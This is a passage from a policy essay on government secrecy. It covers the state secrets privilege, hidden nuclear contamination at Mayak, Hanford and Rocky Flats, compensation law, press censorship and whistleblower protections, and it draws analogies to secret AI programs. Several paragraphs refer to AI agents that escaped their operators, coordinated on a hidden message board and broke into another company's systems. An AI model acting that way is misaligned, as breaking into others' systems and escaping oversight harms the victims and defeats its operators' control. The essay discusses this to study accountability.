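| Earlier test results and alerts | To show that staff knew of the danger | The known record of B-29 engine fires |
| The laboratory's safety rules | To show that staff broke a binding rule | Nothing, because the government denied that the orders existed |
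| The model itself | To let an expert reproduce the failure | Wreckage, and other planes of the same type |

The logs would be the hardest to replace, because staff may not know what the agents did. OpenAI's staff had not known about the message board, and outside investigators learned the agents' motives from transcripts. Without such records, the hospital's lawyers could question every laboratory employee and still not learn why the agents attacked.

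To overcome the discretionary function exception, the hospital would have to show that officials broke a binding rule, which it could hardly do if the rule was secret.

The B-29's secret electronics had nothing to do with the fire, so a court could in principle have examined the engines and left the electronics out. In the hospital's case, the secret technology would itself have caused the damage, so a judge would find it much harder to examine the cause while keeping the technology out of the case.

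The hospital would still have its own computer records, which might show how the agents got in and what they damaged. But it would have to prove that the agents belonged to the government. *Zubaydah* suggests that a court might refuse to make officials or contractors confirm this, even if newspapers had already reported it. Courts sometimes infer negligence from an accident that rarely happens when people are careful, but they have little experience of how often AI agents escape even when their operators are careful.

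Suing a private developer might not avoid the problem. *Hencely* lets injured people sue a contractor that departed from its orders, but the orders could be classified, and a judge might dismiss the suit because the contractor could not show them in its defense. Secrecy can also block complaints from insiders. In early 2003, a claim of privilege ended a suit by an engineer who had accused a defense contractor of submitting false test results for an antimissile vehicle.

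Secrecy can defeat injured people without the privilege too, and many who blamed nuclear weapons work for their illnesses lost on other grounds.

### Should judges have to read the evidence?

In January 2008, Senators Edward Kennedy, Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill, S. 2533, that would have required judges to examine the evidence themselves before ruling on a claim of privilege or dismissing a suit because of it. The government would have had to provide a substitute for privileged evidence, such as an unclassified summary, where it could do so safely. Louis Fisher, who had worked for Congress for 38 years, called the bill thoughtful and constructive in his testimony, *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*. The full Senate never voted on it.

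The Justice Department argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for protecting national security information, and that judges should not second-guess decisions about what to keep secret. Judges may not recognize what a foreign spy could learn by combining a harmless-looking detail with other information. Aldisert wrote similarly of the B-29 papers that nobody could say with certainty what would have interested the Soviet Union 50 years earlier. Each additional reader also makes a leak a little more likely.

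These are good reasons for a judge to give weight to an official's prediction of harm, but weaker reasons for refusing to read the document. Kirkpatrick would not have needed expertise in espionage to see that the B-29 report was mostly about engines. Judges already read classified papers in criminal cases and suits over public records. On September 30, 2026, for example, a federal judge in New York ordered the government to give him a secret legal memo on its military strikes against boats. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that sued, says that he will decide whether the public may see it.

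Private review by a judge would work less well for AI. A judge can understand a maintenance order, but may not know which of many thousands of messages between AI agents matter, or whether a summary of them is fair. Some reformers want to let courts appoint an outside expert to examine the evidence. An AI case would almost certainly need an expert who has a security clearance and no ties to the program.

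The Justice Department has also tried to limit its own use of the privilege. Since 2009 its policy has been not to claim the privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and to have senior officials review each claim. It also promised to refer credible accusations of wrongdoing to an inspector general if the privilege prevented a court from hearing them. A referral could have helped in a case like the widows', since an inspector general could have read the accident report. But the department decides whether its own claims meet the standard, and an inspector general can't award damages.

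Congress could instead revive Kirkpatrick's solution and let the government keep its secret if it pays for the injury. Secrecy would then cost the government money, and no one outside the program would have to read the evidence. The main objection is that people could invent accusations against secret programs, knowing that the government could not answer them without revealing secrets. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the rule to people who can prove physical injury or property damage with evidence that isn't secret, and by capping what they receive.

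## Mayak, Hanford and Rocky Flats: accidents hidden by secrecy

The widows in *Reynolds* knew that a plane had crashed, but people living near nuclear weapons plants often did not know that anything had gone wrong, so they had no reason to sue. Mayak, in the southern Urals of the Soviet Union, and Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for bombs. Rocky Flats, near Denver, turned plutonium into the cores that set off nuclear warheads. All three contaminated their surroundings, and outsiders learned of it between a few years and 36 years later.

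| Site | What happened | How outsiders learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak | Waste tank exploded, September 1957 | An exiled Soviet biologist wrote about it in 1976; Moscow admitted it in 1989 | 19 years (nearly 32 until the admission) |
| Hanford | Deliberate release of radioactive iodine, December 1949 | The Energy Department released old documents in 1986 after public requests | 36 years |
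| Rocky Flats | Illegal handling of waste in the 1980s | Federal agents raided the plant in 1989, partly on a former engineer's information | Several years |

### The explosion at Mayak

The waste in Mayak's underground tanks gave off so much heat that it needed constant cooling. In 1957 one tank's cooling failed and nobody noticed. On September 29 the waste reached about 350°C and exploded, bursting a 160-ton concrete cover, according to Thomas Rabl's history for the Environment & Society Portal. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it threw out about 20 million curies of radioactive material. (A curie measures how many atoms decay each second.) Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) put the amount that spread beyond the site at 2 million curies.

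The fallout settled over an area where 270,000 people lived. The regional press speculated that the strange colors in the sky were polar lights. Within days, officials were making farmers slaughter their livestock and bury their crops, without telling them why. Officials emptied and demolished more than 20 villages, home to over 11,000 people.

People in the worst-hit villages left within ten days, but others stayed for up to 250 days. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts external doses at an estimated 650 to 1,300 milligrays for the first group and 50 to 270 for the second. A chest CT scan delivers roughly 10 milligrays. The authorities could protect people while hiding the reason, but a family that didn't know about the danger couldn't choose to leave early or stop eating its own vegetables.

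Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the disaster in a magazine article in 1976. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then went through Soviet scientific journals, guessing that biologists would have used such a large contaminated area for research. They had published studies of radioactive plants and animals without naming the place, but he could identify it from the species. He concluded that the contamination probably covered more than a thousand square miles east of the city of Kyshtym.

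The CIA could have told the public much earlier that he was broadly right. Rabl writes that informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960. In 1977 a citizens' group obtained some of the CIA's papers under the Freedom of Information Act and accused it of nearly 20 years of silence, as reported in NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. The papers included claims that hundreds of people had died. Later research didn't confirm those deaths but did find a raised cancer risk among exposed villagers.

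In a later memo, CIA staff recommended against releasing an unclassified account, although an advisory panel had suggested one to dispel "greatly exaggerated" stories. Rabl thinks the agency wanted to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about Hanford. It may also have been protecting its informants.

Moscow admitted the explosion in June 1989. Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant* quotes the state news agency, Tass, as saying the discharge was about 2 million curies, compared with 50 million from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. That matches the amount that Akleyev and colleagues say left the site, so Tass apparently omitted the nine tenths that stayed there. Soviet specialists later prepared a report on the accident for other countries. For three decades, most engineers storing similar waste elsewhere had been unable to study what went wrong.

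### A deliberate release at Hanford

After the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, the US Air Force hoped to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making by detecting, from a distance, the radioactive gases that plutonium plants give off. But Hanford now released too little gas for the Air Force to practice on, and instruments on aircraft could not detect it beyond two miles. The Air Force, the plant's contractor (General Electric) and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's bombs, agreed that Hanford would release more.

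To extract plutonium, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which freed iodine-131. This form of iodine collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Hanford normally let fuel cool for at least 90 days, which left less than a thousandth of the iodine. For the test, workers used "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still contained a quarter of its iodine. They also left the scrubbers off, which normally caught about 90% of what escaped.

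The "Green Run" test at Hanford took place on December 2 and 3, 1949. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) gives the recorded release as about 7,800 curies of iodine, almost twice the predicted amount. A 1992 recalculation raised the estimate to about 11,000 curies. The weather was unsuitable for the test, and the cloud hung over the area for days. One official later said the Air Force had insisted on going ahead, but Jack Healy, a Hanford safety specialist who said the decision to proceed was his, remembered no such pressure.

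ACHRE, President Clinton's committee on Cold War radiation experiments, found that contamination on plants had briefly reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Nobody warned the neighbors, and GAO found no estimates of their doses. Scientists did not yet know that children would get most of their dose from the milk of cows grazing on contaminated grass. Hanford's manager called the risk to personnel "negligible" but reported that his safety staff would resist doing it again.

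The test may not have been very useful. The Air Force's secret histories of its atomic intelligence work don't mention it, and a 1952 report on detection methods includes it only in a list of occasions when someone had used a certain instrument.

Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992) recounts that the Green Run became public in 1986, when the government released historical papers in response to public requests. Most of the official report on the test followed in 1989. The Air Force kept several passages secret, but GAO's auditors read them and reported that they contained no sign of an experiment on people. Auditors with clearances can therefore rule out a suspicion without making the secret public.

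The papers also showed that Hanford's ordinary operations had released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine from 1944 to 1947, about 80 times as much as the Green Run. The Energy Department ordered a study of the doses in 1986. Early estimates suggested that some infants had received more than modern limits allow, mainly through milk. A separate study of 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as children found in 2002 that those with higher estimated doses did not have more thyroid disease. The dose estimates were uncertain, so a small effect remains possible.

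Many residents had already made up their minds about the releases. In 1994 a farmer told the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments about a "death mile" where every family had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. The committee doubted that any federally funded study could convince him. Even if the releases did him no harm, secrecy had deprived him of the reassurance that an honest study might have given.

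Residents began suing the contractors in 1990. In 2005 a jury awarded about $545,000 in total to two of the six plaintiffs in a test trial, and the last claims settled in 2015, 66 years after the Green Run.

### How the weapons plants policed themselves

No outside regulator had the power to stop the Green Run. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons plants, set their production targets and wrote their safety rules. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, took over regulation of commercial reactors, while the weapons plants went to what became the Energy Department, which continued to regulate itself.

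In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which requires permits and inspections for hazardous waste, including at federal sites. But the law exempts most nuclear material and does not apply where it conflicts with the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department concluded that the law did not cover the weapons plants' hazardous waste at all. The Justice Department partly agreed in an opinion, arguing that the Energy Department could avoid particular requirements, for example if they would force it to disclose secret weapons data or prevent it from doing its authorized work.

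The first major challenge concerned the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. In May 1983 the Department of Energy admitted that the plant had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups sued, and the department replied that obeying the federal hazardous waste law would expose classified information. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge ruled that the law applied to Y-12. The department still regulated radioactive material, but it now needed permits from environmental regulators for ordinary chemical waste, much of which was not secret.

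### The raid on Rocky Flats

By 1989, the government could therefore prosecute illegal waste handling at a bomb plant. Rockwell International had run Rocky Flats for the Energy Department since 1975. Officials often refused to answer the public's questions about hazards there because the records were classified, according to EBSCO. Workers had mixed waste sludge with cement to make blocks called "pondcrete." They left the blocks in a parking lot for three years, and rain and melting snow washed the crumbling material into the soil.

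James Stone, a former Rockwell engineer, took documents and allegations to the FBI in 1987. In December 1988 the FBI flew over the Rocky Flats plant at night and found signs that an incinerator without a permit was running after hours, as Law Week Colorado's *Rocky Flats Becomes National Environmental Crisis* describes. An agent then arranged a meeting with plant managers on the pretext of briefing them about ecoterrorism. On June 6, 1989, he arrived with nearly 100 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant* reports that investigators seized 135 boxes of records at the plant and 49 more from the Energy Department's offices in New Mexico.

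A grand jury spent two years reviewing the evidence and voted to indict Rockwell, five of its employees and three Energy Department employees, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado. Prosecutors instead agreed to a plea deal in March 1992. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, and nobody from the company or the department faced charges. The jurors were angry enough to write their own report accusing the department and its contractors of an "on-going criminal enterprise" (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992).

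The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reports that a House subcommittee also thought the deal was too lenient. Prosecutors had argued that the department's culture of putting production first made it hard to blame individuals. That may well have been true, but nobody could prosecute the department either. This left the contractor as the only defendant, and it had less at stake than most companies. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called “Rocky Flats”* (Buffer, 2003), an official history of the site, says the contractors "were protected from most financial risks."

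Still, $18.5 million was far more than the $47,500 the plant had agreed to pay a year before the raid for mishandling toxic chemicals. *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste*, in the Los Angeles Times, described that earlier penalty as the largest civil penalty ever imposed on a federal facility. The raid also stopped production, which never resumed, and Rockwell lost the contract. The cleanup took 16 years and cost $7 billion.

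The plant's neighbors sued Rockwell and Dow Chemical, the previous operator, in 1990. They settled for $375 million in 2016, which Courthouse News Service breaks down as $244 million from Rockwell and $131 million from Dow. The government had promised to cover the contractors' costs, so taxpayers paid. Stone, the engineer, also sued on the government's behalf and won before a jury. In 2007 the Supreme Court denied him a share of the money because he had predicted that the pondcrete would fail for a different reason from the one the jury heard.

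### Letting states fine the federal government

Rockwell could be fined because it was a company, but the Energy Department had sovereign immunity. Ohio had sued the department over pollution at a uranium plant in Fernald, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws.

Congress changed part of this within six months. The *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992* lets states inspect federal sites and fine agencies for breaking hazardous waste rules. It also requires the EPA to treat a federal agency like any other violator, although the agency gets a chance to confer before an order becomes final. Federal employees can face criminal penalties, but their agencies remain immune from them.

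The Act has important gaps. It covers only waste law, so it did not undo the Supreme Court's ruling on water pollution. The Energy Department still regulates much of its own radioactive material, which is the main hazard at a plutonium plant.

Inspectors also have to know that a site exists. GAO's *Health and Safety* (1996) found that the EPA had no complete list of classified federal facilities and depended on other agencies to report them. Federal agencies must send environmental impact studies of their major projects to the EPA, but the CIA and the National Security Agency had not been sending them, and EPA reviewers did not know whom to contact there.

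Former workers at the Air Force's secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, tested the new rules by suing over alleged illegal waste disposal. Their suit forced the first EPA inspection of the base, in late 1994. In September 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from publishing the results, so the workers could not find out what the inspectors saw or what they themselves might have breathed in. The state secrets privilege then ended the rest of their case.

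### Why people downwind of bomb tests lost

The atomic bomb tests in Nevada were more public. Between 1951 and 1962, people in Utah could see the flashes, and the Atomic Energy Commission announced many tests in advance, but it assured residents that the fallout was not dangerous. In 1953, several thousand sheep died after a series of tests. The ranchers sued and lost after government witnesses blamed other causes. In 1982, the judge who had heard the case concluded that officials had deceived his court, but an appeals court disagreed and left the original verdict in place.

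In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers and deaths they blamed on fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as test cases. In May 1984 he ruled for ten plaintiffs because officials had failed to measure people's exposure properly or teach them simple precautions, such as washing off dust. Such claims are hard to win because a cancer caused by fallout looks the same as any other.

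The Tenth Circuit reversed the decision in 1987 without deciding whether Jenkins was right about the cancers. It held that the discretionary function exception, which protects officials' policy choices, covered the whole public safety plan, including how much to warn people. Because the commission had given its test managers broad goals and left the details to them, the plaintiffs could not point to a specific binding rule that anyone had broken. The judges expressed sympathy and suggested that the plaintiffs turn to Congress.

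Veterans and others had also sued the contractors that helped run the tests, including the University of California. In October 1984, at Senator John Warner's urging, Congress made a suit against the government the only remedy for injuries from the tests, even for people who had already sued a contractor. Supporters argued that the contractors had acted on the government's behalf and that the government would have to pay their bills anyway. The law looked fairer at the time than it does now, because Jenkins had ruled against the government only five months earlier. By the end of 1987, courts had upheld the law and overturned his ruling.

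### The compensation law

In 1990 Congress apologized to the victims and passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. Applicants have to show that they lived in a listed area during the tests, took part in them or worked in the uranium industry, and later developed a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation made them ill. This avoids the scientific problem that makes these cases hard to win in court, but it also means paying some people whose cancer had another cause. By 2024 the program had paid $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 people, according to Cronkite News' *Navajo Nation rallies at U.S. Capitol for radiation compensation* (2024).

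The program stopped taking claims in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised payments from $50,000 to $100,000 for people exposed to fallout and from $75,000 to $100,000 for test participants, and extended the program to more places. It also added people who lived near certain waste dumps from the wartime bomb program. Legis1 reports that they get at least $50,000, or $25,000 for their survivors, and have filed more than 23,000 claims.

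The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date* (2026) shows that by February 26 the government had approved 1,946 claims under the new terms, worth about $137 million, and denied none. Another 12,022 were pending. Filing closes again on December 31, 2027. Stone (2025) argues that these repeated deadlines keep survivors unsure whether Congress will renew the program.

The law still does not cover fallout from Hanford or contamination from Rocky Flats. A bill introduced in the House in August 2026 would add Colorado, Guam and other places (Rep. Moylan's office, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026).

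Compensation of this kind helps victims but does little to deter anyone. The Treasury made the first payments about 40 years after the first Nevada tests, when most of the people who had planned the tests had retired or died.

### What secrecy law adds to ordinary concealment

Companies hide dangerous pollution too. In 1984 DuPont, which had run Hanford during the war, found that the chemical PFOA from its Teflon factory in West Virginia had gotten into the local tap water. The public learned of it about 17 years later, after a farmer sued over his dying cows and his lawyer got the company's files through discovery. DuPont settled with the EPA for $16.5 million in 2005, and in 2017 it and a former subsidiary settled about 3,550 injury claims for $671 million.

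This looks a lot like Rocky Flats, where the problem was mostly ordinary concealment. Burning waste without a permit isn't a military secret, and the plant's managers had the same reasons to hide it as managers at any other factory. Classification mainly gave officials a convenient answer to the public's questions.

At Hanford, secrecy law did more to keep people uninformed. A Hanford scientist who leaked the Green Run could have gone to prison, while a DuPont chemist who leaked the test results in 1984 might have lost a job. The farmer's lawyer could get a court order for DuPont's files, but Hanford's neighbors had never heard of the Green Run, so they could not have asked for papers about it. Wartime press censorship had also set the habit of keeping quiet about the plant.

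There were good reasons for some of this secrecy. ACHRE accepted that the Soviets might have hidden their plants better if they had known how the Air Force meant to find them. But it distinguished between keeping a project's purpose secret and hiding the fact that people were at risk, and officials often hid the risk because they feared the public's reaction. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an Agriculture Department specialist to measure radiation in farmers' animals without alarming the farmers. Before the Army scattered radioactive dust and pellets in the Utah desert to test a weapon, a memo warned President Truman of an "adverse public reaction" if people learned of the tests too soon. Unlike the government, a company that hid a risk for that reason could not have made it a crime to reveal the risk.

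In the long run, government secrecy has one advantage for outsiders over corporate secrecy, because the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies but not to companies. Requests for federal records revealed the Green Run and the CIA's papers on Mayak, whereas a company can often shred old files legally. But GAO found that the government's records of radiation releases were incomplete, and outsiders had to wait three or four decades for these warnings.

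The delays in disclosing accidents at these sites can't show how much longer states keep secrets than companies do, because nobody can count the accidents that stayed secret.

### Is radiation a fair comparison for AI?

Radiation resembles some AI risks quite closely. People can't see it, they depend on experts to tell them if they are in danger, and the government has military reasons to keep the details secret. Bomb tests also spread a small risk over a huge number of people. If a secret AI system wrongly flagged one traveler in a thousand as a threat, each flagged traveler might blame bad luck, just as each cancer patient in Utah might have had cancer without the tests.

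But radiation leaves evidence that the responsible agency can't control. In September 1949 Healy found traces of the first Soviet bomb on an air filter near Hanford, on the other side of the world from the test. Medvedev found evidence of Mayak's accident in papers about fish and plants. Scientists estimated Hanford's radiation doses more than 40 years later, using production records, weather data and the known decay of iodine. An AI model's mistakes may leave no trace outside the computers of the agency that runs it, and if the agency deletes the model and its logs, nobody can reconstruct what it did.

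Some AI accidents should be much easier to notice than radiation. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents within days because they were inside its own systems. The victim of such a break-in can find out much sooner than someone who develops a tumor 20 years after exposure to radiation, though it may never learn who was responsible. The comparison with Hanford therefore fits surveillance, screening and targeting systems better than agents that break into other people's computers.

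ACHRE gave "a qualified yes" to the question of whether something like the Green Run could happen again. It recommended that an independent panel review secret releases in advance and that the EPA permanently keep key documents on its oversight of classified programs. In a draft response, a group of federal agencies accepted the recordkeeping recommendation but questioned the need for the panel. Records might matter even more for AI, because there will be no contaminated soil to test if an agency fails to keep them.

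## Secret programs and the press: censorship, injunctions and leak prosecutions

People living near Hanford waited 36 years to learn of the Green Run. A newspaper could have told them within days if someone at the plant had talked and an editor had been willing to print the story. The US government has tried to prevent such stories by asking editors not to publish, asking judges to forbid publication, and prosecuting people who give secrets to reporters. It now relies mainly on prosecution. Newspapers are still largely free to print the secrets they obtain, but fear of prosecution discourages people from sharing them.

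### Wartime censorship by request

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship in December 1941 and put Byron Price, a senior editor at the Associated Press, in charge. Its staff could open international mail, but its rules for the press were voluntary and carried no fines. The office's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) addresses each station manager as "a voluntary censor." According to PBS, the basic test under the guidelines was whether an enemy would like to have the information.

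On June 28, 1943, Price sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station, according to *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017). He asked them not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, atomic fission, or the military use of things like heavy water and cyclotrons. The note revealed to thousands of editors that atomic energy mattered to the war, but Price also listed several elements that had little to do with the bomb, which made the real subject harder to guess.

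Most editors complied, but the secret leaked more often than its later reputation suggests. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said in an interview carried by WQXR that a major newspaper broke the atomic request in some way every couple of weeks. In March 1944 a Cleveland columnist back from a vacation in New Mexico described a forbidden city run by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Officials talked too; the Marshall Foundation (2023) cites a general who said a plant in east Tennessee was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. Army investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which information about the bomb project reached unauthorized people.

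No article put the pieces together, so most Americans first heard of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union already knew much about it from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Secrecy also hid the project from people who might have checked it. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated wasteful war spending, agreed in 1943 not to look into the Hanford plant.

The system depended on editors who supported the war and trusted Price. Prosecution had already proved difficult. In June 1942 the Chicago Tribune reported that the Navy had known the makeup of the Japanese fleet before the Battle of Midway, which implied that the Americans had broken a Japanese code. The government asked a grand jury to indict the newspaper, but the jurors refused after the Navy would not explain the codebreaking to them.

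### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing that several administrations had misled the public about the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it. After three installments, the Nixon administration stopped the Times by winning a temporary prior restraint, a court order that forbids publication in advance. On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint.

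The ruling was narrower than its reputation. All nine justices wrote separately, and only two came close to ruling out prior restraints altogether. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Justice Byron White warned that newspapers might face prosecution after they published. Justice Thurgood Marshall stressed that Congress had declined to let the president stop publication this way, which left open whether a restraint would be upheld if a law did allow it.

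### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the government ask a court to stop people from disclosing Restricted Data. This covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has released it. Other national security information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret," so a bomb design is secret even if a physicist works it out alone at home. Goodale (1979), who had been the New York Times' lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

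Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, used interviews and public sources to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. When the editors of *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, sent part of his article to the Energy Department for checking, the government sued to stop publication.

Judge Robert Warren first urged the two sides to settle on voluntary cuts, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from the time. The government argued that the article would speed the spread of hydrogen bombs. It had to show a reasonable likelihood of success and irreparable harm, under the standard set out in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Scientists gave sworn statements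 for both sides, some of which *The United States vs. The Progressive* reprints. One government witness found a significant amount of properly classified information in the article, while several university physicists supported the magazine.

Warren barred publication on March 26, 1979. The Free Speech Center quotes his view that there was "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details." He had a point, since people can argue about nuclear weapons without knowing how to build one. But Morland also wanted to show that the details were not really secret, which he could hardly do without printing them.

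When the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, he replied in a classified opinion, which the defendants were not allowed to read. In May a researcher working for the defense found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter describing much of what Morland had found. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court has decided whether the government can control a fact that a private person works out without its help.

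A British court order went much further. In 2022 an official accidentally emailed out a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked for refuge because of their work with British forces. The Ministry of Defence discovered this in August 2023 and obtained an injunction that forbade journalists even to reveal that it existed. The ministry set up a relocation program that cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and Parliament and voters knew nothing about it. A judge lifted the order in July 2025, after a review for the government found that the leak was much less likely to put people in danger than officials had feared.

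### Punishing the source

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, if the giver has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Despite the law's name, prosecutors seldom use it against spies and more often use it against people who took, kept or passed on sensitive information without permission (Durkin, *Trump faces Espionage Act charges, which covers a lot more than spying*, 2023).

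| Person | What they disclosed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg | The Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Judge dismissed the case in 1973 over government misconduct |
| Samuel Morison, Navy analyst | Satellite photos of a Soviet aircraft carrier, 1984 | Two-year sentence; later pardoned |
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | Hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables, 2010 | 35-year sentence; freed after about seven |
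| Edward Snowden, National Security Agency (NSA) contractor | Mass collection of Americans' phone records, among much else, 2013 | Charged; lives in Russia |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | Report on Russian hacking of US election systems, 2017 | Five years and three months |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst and contractor | Documents on drone strikes, published in 2015 | Three years and nine months |

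The law does not excuse a leaker who acted in the public interest. The jury decides only what the defendant did and knew, though a judge can consider motive at sentencing. Documents leaked by Daniel Hale indicated that nearly nine out of ten people killed in American airstrikes during one five-month operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. Prosecutors asked the judge to keep his motives out of the trial, and he pleaded guilty before it began.

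The government has a reasonable argument for this rule. Millions of people hold clearances, and if a good motive were a defense, each of them could decide which secrets to keep. Prosecutors might also have to reveal more secrets to show that a leaker had judged badly. As a compromise, Canada lets some of its officials raise a public-interest defense, but ordinarily only if they first reported the problem through official channels and got no adequate response.

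Snowden's case shows that a leak can succeed as a check while the leaker still faces prison. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the phone program, and weeks later Congress ended the bulk collection. Some senators had known about the program for years, but secrecy rules kept them from telling voters.

Publishers have mostly escaped prosecution. The main exception is Julian Assange, whose website WikiLeaks published Manning's files. In 2024 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Espionage Act and went free because the five years he had spent in a British prison counted as his sentence. Because of the plea deal, no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment protects a publisher in his position.

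### What cleared staff may lawfully do

Intelligence employees and contractors who find a problem in a secret program can report it legally. A 1998 law lets them take an "urgent concern" to their agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first notify the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely.

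An "urgent concern" includes a serious abuse or a violation of law, but not a difference of opinion on public policy. An engineer's complaint that an AI model is too unreliable to choose targets might therefore not qualify. The complaint would be much stronger if a rule required a certain test and nobody had run it.

The whistleblower process worked in 2019, but only barely. An intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting intelligence chief withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice, releasing it only after weeks of public pressure. The House then impeached Trump. Trump fired the inspector general in 2020 and more than a dozen others in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

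Federal law forbids agencies to punish intelligence employees for properly reporting wrongdoing, and since 2018 it has covered contractors' staff too. Snowden, who worked for a contractor, had no such protection from being fired when he leaked in 2013. But workers who suffer reprisals must rely on inspectors general, whose review panel can only recommend a remedy. Losing a clearance usually means losing the job. Courts rarely help, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the executive branch decides who should have a clearance.

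The protection for an AI company's engineers therefore depends heavily on which agency they serve. If a developer fired an engineer for reporting a danger on an ordinary Pentagon contract, the engineer could complain to the inspector general and eventually sue the developer. The law that allows this excludes contractors' staff who report on the activities of the intelligence agency they work for. State laws that protect company whistleblowers don't help either, since they don't authorize anyone to disclose classified information to a state official.

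Members of Congress have more freedom to disclose secrets because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing, the night before the Supreme Court ruled. Few have followed his example, partly because Congress can punish its own members and remove them from committees.

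### Permission to publish

People who leave secret work often need the government's permission to write about it. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the chaotic American withdrawal from Saigon without submitting it for the review his employment agreement required. The government did not claim that the book contained any secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that he still had to hand over all his earnings from the book, about $140,000. The majority reasoned that an agency must be able to check for secrets before publication, and that its foreign sources need to trust it to do so.

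The duty to submit writing for this prepublication review can last for life. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, but former officials have complained of long delays and cuts that protected the agency's image. In 2021 an appeals court rejected a broad challenge to the system by five former officials. An AI researcher who moved from a secret program to a university might need approval to publish a paper on model failures, and the journal's readers would not know what the reviewers had removed.

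### Reporters under pressure in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew rules that had mostly kept prosecutors from seizing journalists' records or making them testify in leak investigations. On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson. They took two laptops, her phone and other devices, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). The agents were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a contractor, and told Natanson she was not the target.

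*In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes what it calls the first search of a reporter's home in a national security leak case. A 1980 law severely limits searches of journalists, but prosecutors did not mention it when they asked for the warrant. The magistrate judge, William Porter, said the omission had damaged his confidence in them. In February he decided that the court would search the reporter's devices itself. The government objected, but a second judge agreed with Porter in May and held that the 1980 law barred the government from searching the protected material.

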